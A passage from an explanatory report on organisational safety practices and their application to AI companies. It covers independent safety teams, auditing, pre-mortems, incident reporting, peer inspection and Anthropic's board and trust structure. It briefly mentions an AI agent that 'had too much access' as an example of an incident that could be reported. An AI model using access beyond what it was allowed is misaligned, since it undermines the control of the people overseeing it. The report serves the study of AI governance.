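The trial was small, its firms had volunteered, and it measured productivity rather than accidents. The consultants taught quality control, which is very different from Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. So the trial shows that management advice can cause large improvements, but it doesn't show that every branch of organisational research deserves the same trust.

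### Does a good safety climate prevent accidents?

Safety climate is how much staff believe their managers care about safety compared with speed and cost. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many studies of safety climate and injuries. They found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's climate and its later injuries, so climate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in injuries. Past injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, probably because people who see a colleague get hurt think less of their managers.

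Experiments are rarer, but Dov Zohar published one in 2002. Supervisors at a maintenance centre received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety, and their own managers saw the results. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while the comparison groups didn't improve in the same way. This suggests that supervisors' priorities cause some of the difference in safety.

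A practice that works in a careful study can also disappoint when it becomes mandatory. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals that introduced a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to use one. David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of them in 2014 and found no significant fall in deaths, although the hospitals reported near-perfect use. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, but some surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns AI developers against "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" of this kind.

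Factories and hospitals resemble AI companies most closely in routine work. At an AI company, someone has to watch the alarms, control who can start a training run and tell the next shift what went wrong. A factory manager would recognise the unanswered alarm that David Robinson described at OpenAI. Hospitals, like AI companies, employ many highly trained people who may be reluctant to correct one another. But neither factories nor hospitals offer a close parallel to the decision to release a new kind of model before a rival does, when nobody knows how to measure its dangers.

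Researchers can't use an ordinary trial to test whether a remedy prevents catastrophes, because there are too few companies and too few catastrophes. Suppose 2% of releases cause serious harm and a remedy would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 releases with the remedy and 2,300 without it.

A company could learn faster by planting known faults in its own test results and counting how many reach the decision-maker. If a remedy raised that share from 50% to 70%, about 90 planted faults with the remedy and 90 without it would be enough to detect the difference. The company would have to correct the false results before anyone acted on them.

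### A safety function outside the product team

Testers will hesitate to delay a launch if the head of the product decides whether they get promoted. Barkett and colleagues therefore want safety staff to report through a separate line and to be able to delay a release even if managers under pressure to ship object.

The closest evidence comes from banks. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive earned better returns during the financial crisis. In 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reported that American banks with stronger and more independent risk departments before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Neither study was an experiment, and a bank that was already cautious might have both appointed a powerful risk officer and lent carefully.

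NASA gave its engineers more independent authority after *Columbia*, and the shuttle's remaining 22 flights all returned safely. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss was already about 68%.

A separate safety team may hear about a model late because product staff stop inviting it to meetings. Even if it is independent of the product team, it may not be independent of the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses each model, but Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The nonprofit's safety committee can then halt the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, which reduces his conflict of interest. Many of the other directors sit on the company's board as well, and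 the tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. From October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, was also the officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy. He surely understood the models, but he was helping to judge work he also led. Google DeepMind relies largely on review councils inside Google.

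### Who pays the auditor?

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they check. At an AI company, they might check whether testers got as much time as the company promised in its policy and whether anyone acted on the results. Their work is of little use if they check only that the right documents exist.

The best experiment on auditing tested outside auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely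 to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

This is stronger evidence than exists for almost any other remedy, and it supports Barkett and colleagues' proposal that someone other than AI companies should pay the outside evaluators who assess them. The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 would probably be more reliable if the companies didn't choose the auditors. But AI evaluations are harder to check than smoke measurements, which an inspector can repeat with the same kind of instrument. Two good researchers may test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

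### Written answers and pre-mortems

Barkett and colleagues also recommend that managers answer formal safety objections in writing, and that the objections go to senior people directly, bypassing the managers under pressure to ship. Managers would find it harder to ignore an engineer they had to answer, and investigators could later see who had known what.

For decades, America's nuclear regulator has had a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a decision, but good evidence that such procedures prevent accidents is hard to find. Requiring managers to answer objections in writing can fail if lawyers advise staff to put less in writing, or if managers become good at writing polite refusals. Year after year, NASA produced signed justifications for flying with damaged O-rings. Written answers would be more useful if managers also had to state what evidence would change their decision.

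In a pre-mortem, which takes about an hour, team members imagine that their project has already failed badly and write down why. The exercise makes criticism part of the job, so nobody looks disloyal. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised it, cited 1989 research in a 2007 article as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But that research looked at the explanations people produced without testing whether they were right.

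In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but the study couldn't show whether pre-mortems lead to better decisions. Daniela Amodei's advice to imagine everything that could go wrong is close to a pre-mortem, though a company gains little from the exercise if nobody may move the launch date.

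### Reporting mistakes without blame

In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots.

The aviation regulator set up a reporting system the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

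Flying has become much safer since then, but better radar, simulators and cockpit warnings also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The health service in England and Wales copied the idea and collected a huge number of reports. In 2016 the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that health care had focused on how many reports it collected and neglected the investigations that made aviation's system useful.

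AI companies have only parts of such a system. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These reports are compulsory and concern serious events, so they don't give an engineer a safe way to admit that an agent briefly had too much access but did no damage. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous system like aviation's, but it would be hard to keep anonymous because perhaps only six people have seen a particular fault in an unreleased model, while thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake.

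### Inspection by rivals

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant and then grade it. Chief executives learn the grades in private, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. Engineers who run similar reactors are hard to fool, and they have a strong reason to be strict because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant.

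In 1988 the institute sent a scathing assessment to the owner of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had slept on duty, and the company's top two executives soon left. But the regulator had already shut the plant the year before, so the effect of peer pressure is hard to separate from that of the threat of government action. Inspectors from both the institute and the regulator also missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

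Peer schemes without penalties have a worse record. The chemical industry created one called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members hadn't improved their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies.

Outside inspections seem to reduce accidents. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections, and reported in 2012 that injuries there fell by about 9% compared with similar workplaces. But those inspectors worked for the government, looked for familiar hazards and could impose fines.

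In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, which is the closest AI developers have come to peer inspection. The tests covered the models, not how the companies make decisions. A full inspection would be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry, where utilities mostly served separate regions and so competed less. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great commercial value to OpenAI.

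### Protected channels for staff

A protected channel lets an employee report a danger without going through their manager. In 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed internal hotline records at American companies and found that companies with more reports later paid less in government fines and faced fewer lawsuits. As with Amy Edmondson's hospital units, a large number of reports may be a good sign. But the companies that encouraged reporting may also have been better run in other ways.

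SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and brief directors at least every quarter. Its main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage critical risks, so an engineer who finds a problem during other work may get less protection. OpenAI had already published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's scaling policy already provided for anonymous reports of violations.

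A channel fails if people don't trust it, and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may have damaged that trust.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety function | Comparisons of banks | Partial at OpenAI and Anthropic; mostly internal at Google DeepMind |
| Audit | Randomised trial of pollution auditors | A few limited outside reviews; companies still agree the terms |
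| Written answers to objections | Little beyond argument | No general duty announced |
| Pre-mortems | Small experiments on confidence | No formal requirement announced |
| No-fault reporting | Aviation's record, with many other causes | Compulsory reports in California; some sharing between companies |
| Peer inspection | Nuclear industry's record; study of random government inspections | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
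| Protected channels | Hotline records | Required of large developers in California |

Outside auditing has the best evidence. The evidence for pre-mortems is much weaker, but they take almost no time or money, so a company needs less proof before trying one.

### Who controls Anthropic?

A chief executive can overrule a safety team even when the team does everything right, so it matters who can replace the chief executive. According to the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, two special shares largely determine who can do so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, and the seven founders jointly hold the other. Neither share entitles its holder to any of the company's profits.

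| Who | What they control | What they can block | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | Anything a board majority can block, if its directors agree | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| The founders | 50.1% of general stockholder votes; the other three directors | Any proposal that needs a majority of those votes | Most of them must agree |
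| Employees | Votes on a few matters | A disputed choice or removal of one trust director | The board's nominating committee must first object |
| Public stockholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Nothing unless the founders are divided | The founders' share outvotes them |

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade their directors to act or replace them with people who would. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who studied the prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit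 rule requiring such decisions to go to the board.

The trust could also lose its board majority. One of the four directors the trustees choose is "designated", and if the nominating committee objects to their choice of that director, or to their removing that director without alleging misconduct, employees vote on the matter (凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026)). Without that seat, the trust and the founders would choose three directors each. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating committee, so she can help contest the trust's choice. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do the committee's job, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

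When Anthropic filed the prospectus, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors on each side. Under the rules in force earlier that month, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. The trustees can strengthen the trust's claim to a majority by keeping all four seats filled.

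#### When founder control ends and how the trust can change

The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, issuing more stock can't dilute it. If no majority of the remaining founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of public stockholders (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four founders can therefore direct the vote while all seven remain, and two could if only three remained.

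Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. If they all give away 80% of their shares, as pledged, they will own about 2% but still hold 50.1% of the vote. Most of them are in their thirties or forties, so they could keep that majority for decades. Once their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

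The trust's power has no end date, but in 2023 Anthropic said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found that, before the share sale, the company's certificate allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. Any way around this requirement would be in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trustees, the trust is much better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

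#### Do the founders protect the mission or escape a check?

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter illustrates what the founders want to prevent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, argued that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors had a legal duty to accept it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Anthropic's directors may weigh the public benefit as well as the price, and the founders can defeat a merger that stockholders want. They could also support a long pause in training without fearing that investors would vote them out. This is an advantage because an indefinite halt would probably be very unpopular with stockholders.

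The trust would already prevent a bidder from choosing most of the board. The founders' vote adds a defence against investors who want to change the rules and weaken the trust. But it also gives the founders power over the trust, and it is hard to have that defence without giving them that power.

Stock prices can't show whether founders' control is good for safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that such companies start with a higher valuation than others but lose that advantage within about six to nine years. The second result suggests founders' control becomes less valuable over time, but both studies measured returns to investors, who may profit from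 a risky release.

Founder control is a good defence against amoral drift, but it does little about the normalisation of deviance, which can affect founders as easily as anyone else. A founder who has approved 20 safe releases may be the last person to notice that the standard has slipped. The trustees are better placed to notice, but they need enough expertise to recognise a slip. In October the four trustees were a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

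The founders also helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic could reduce the gamble by adding a trustee who has worked on AI safety and stating which releases need the board's approval. OpenAI's structure is clearer on that point.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that its directors could overrule a popular chief executive and keep their seats. OpenAI's board tried in 2023 and failed when most of the staff threatened to leave. If Anthropic's trustees ever tried to replace their designated director during a dispute over a dangerous model, employees might get to vote on it. A vote would be more orderly than mass resignation, but the employees' shares would still give them a financial reason to oppose a pause.
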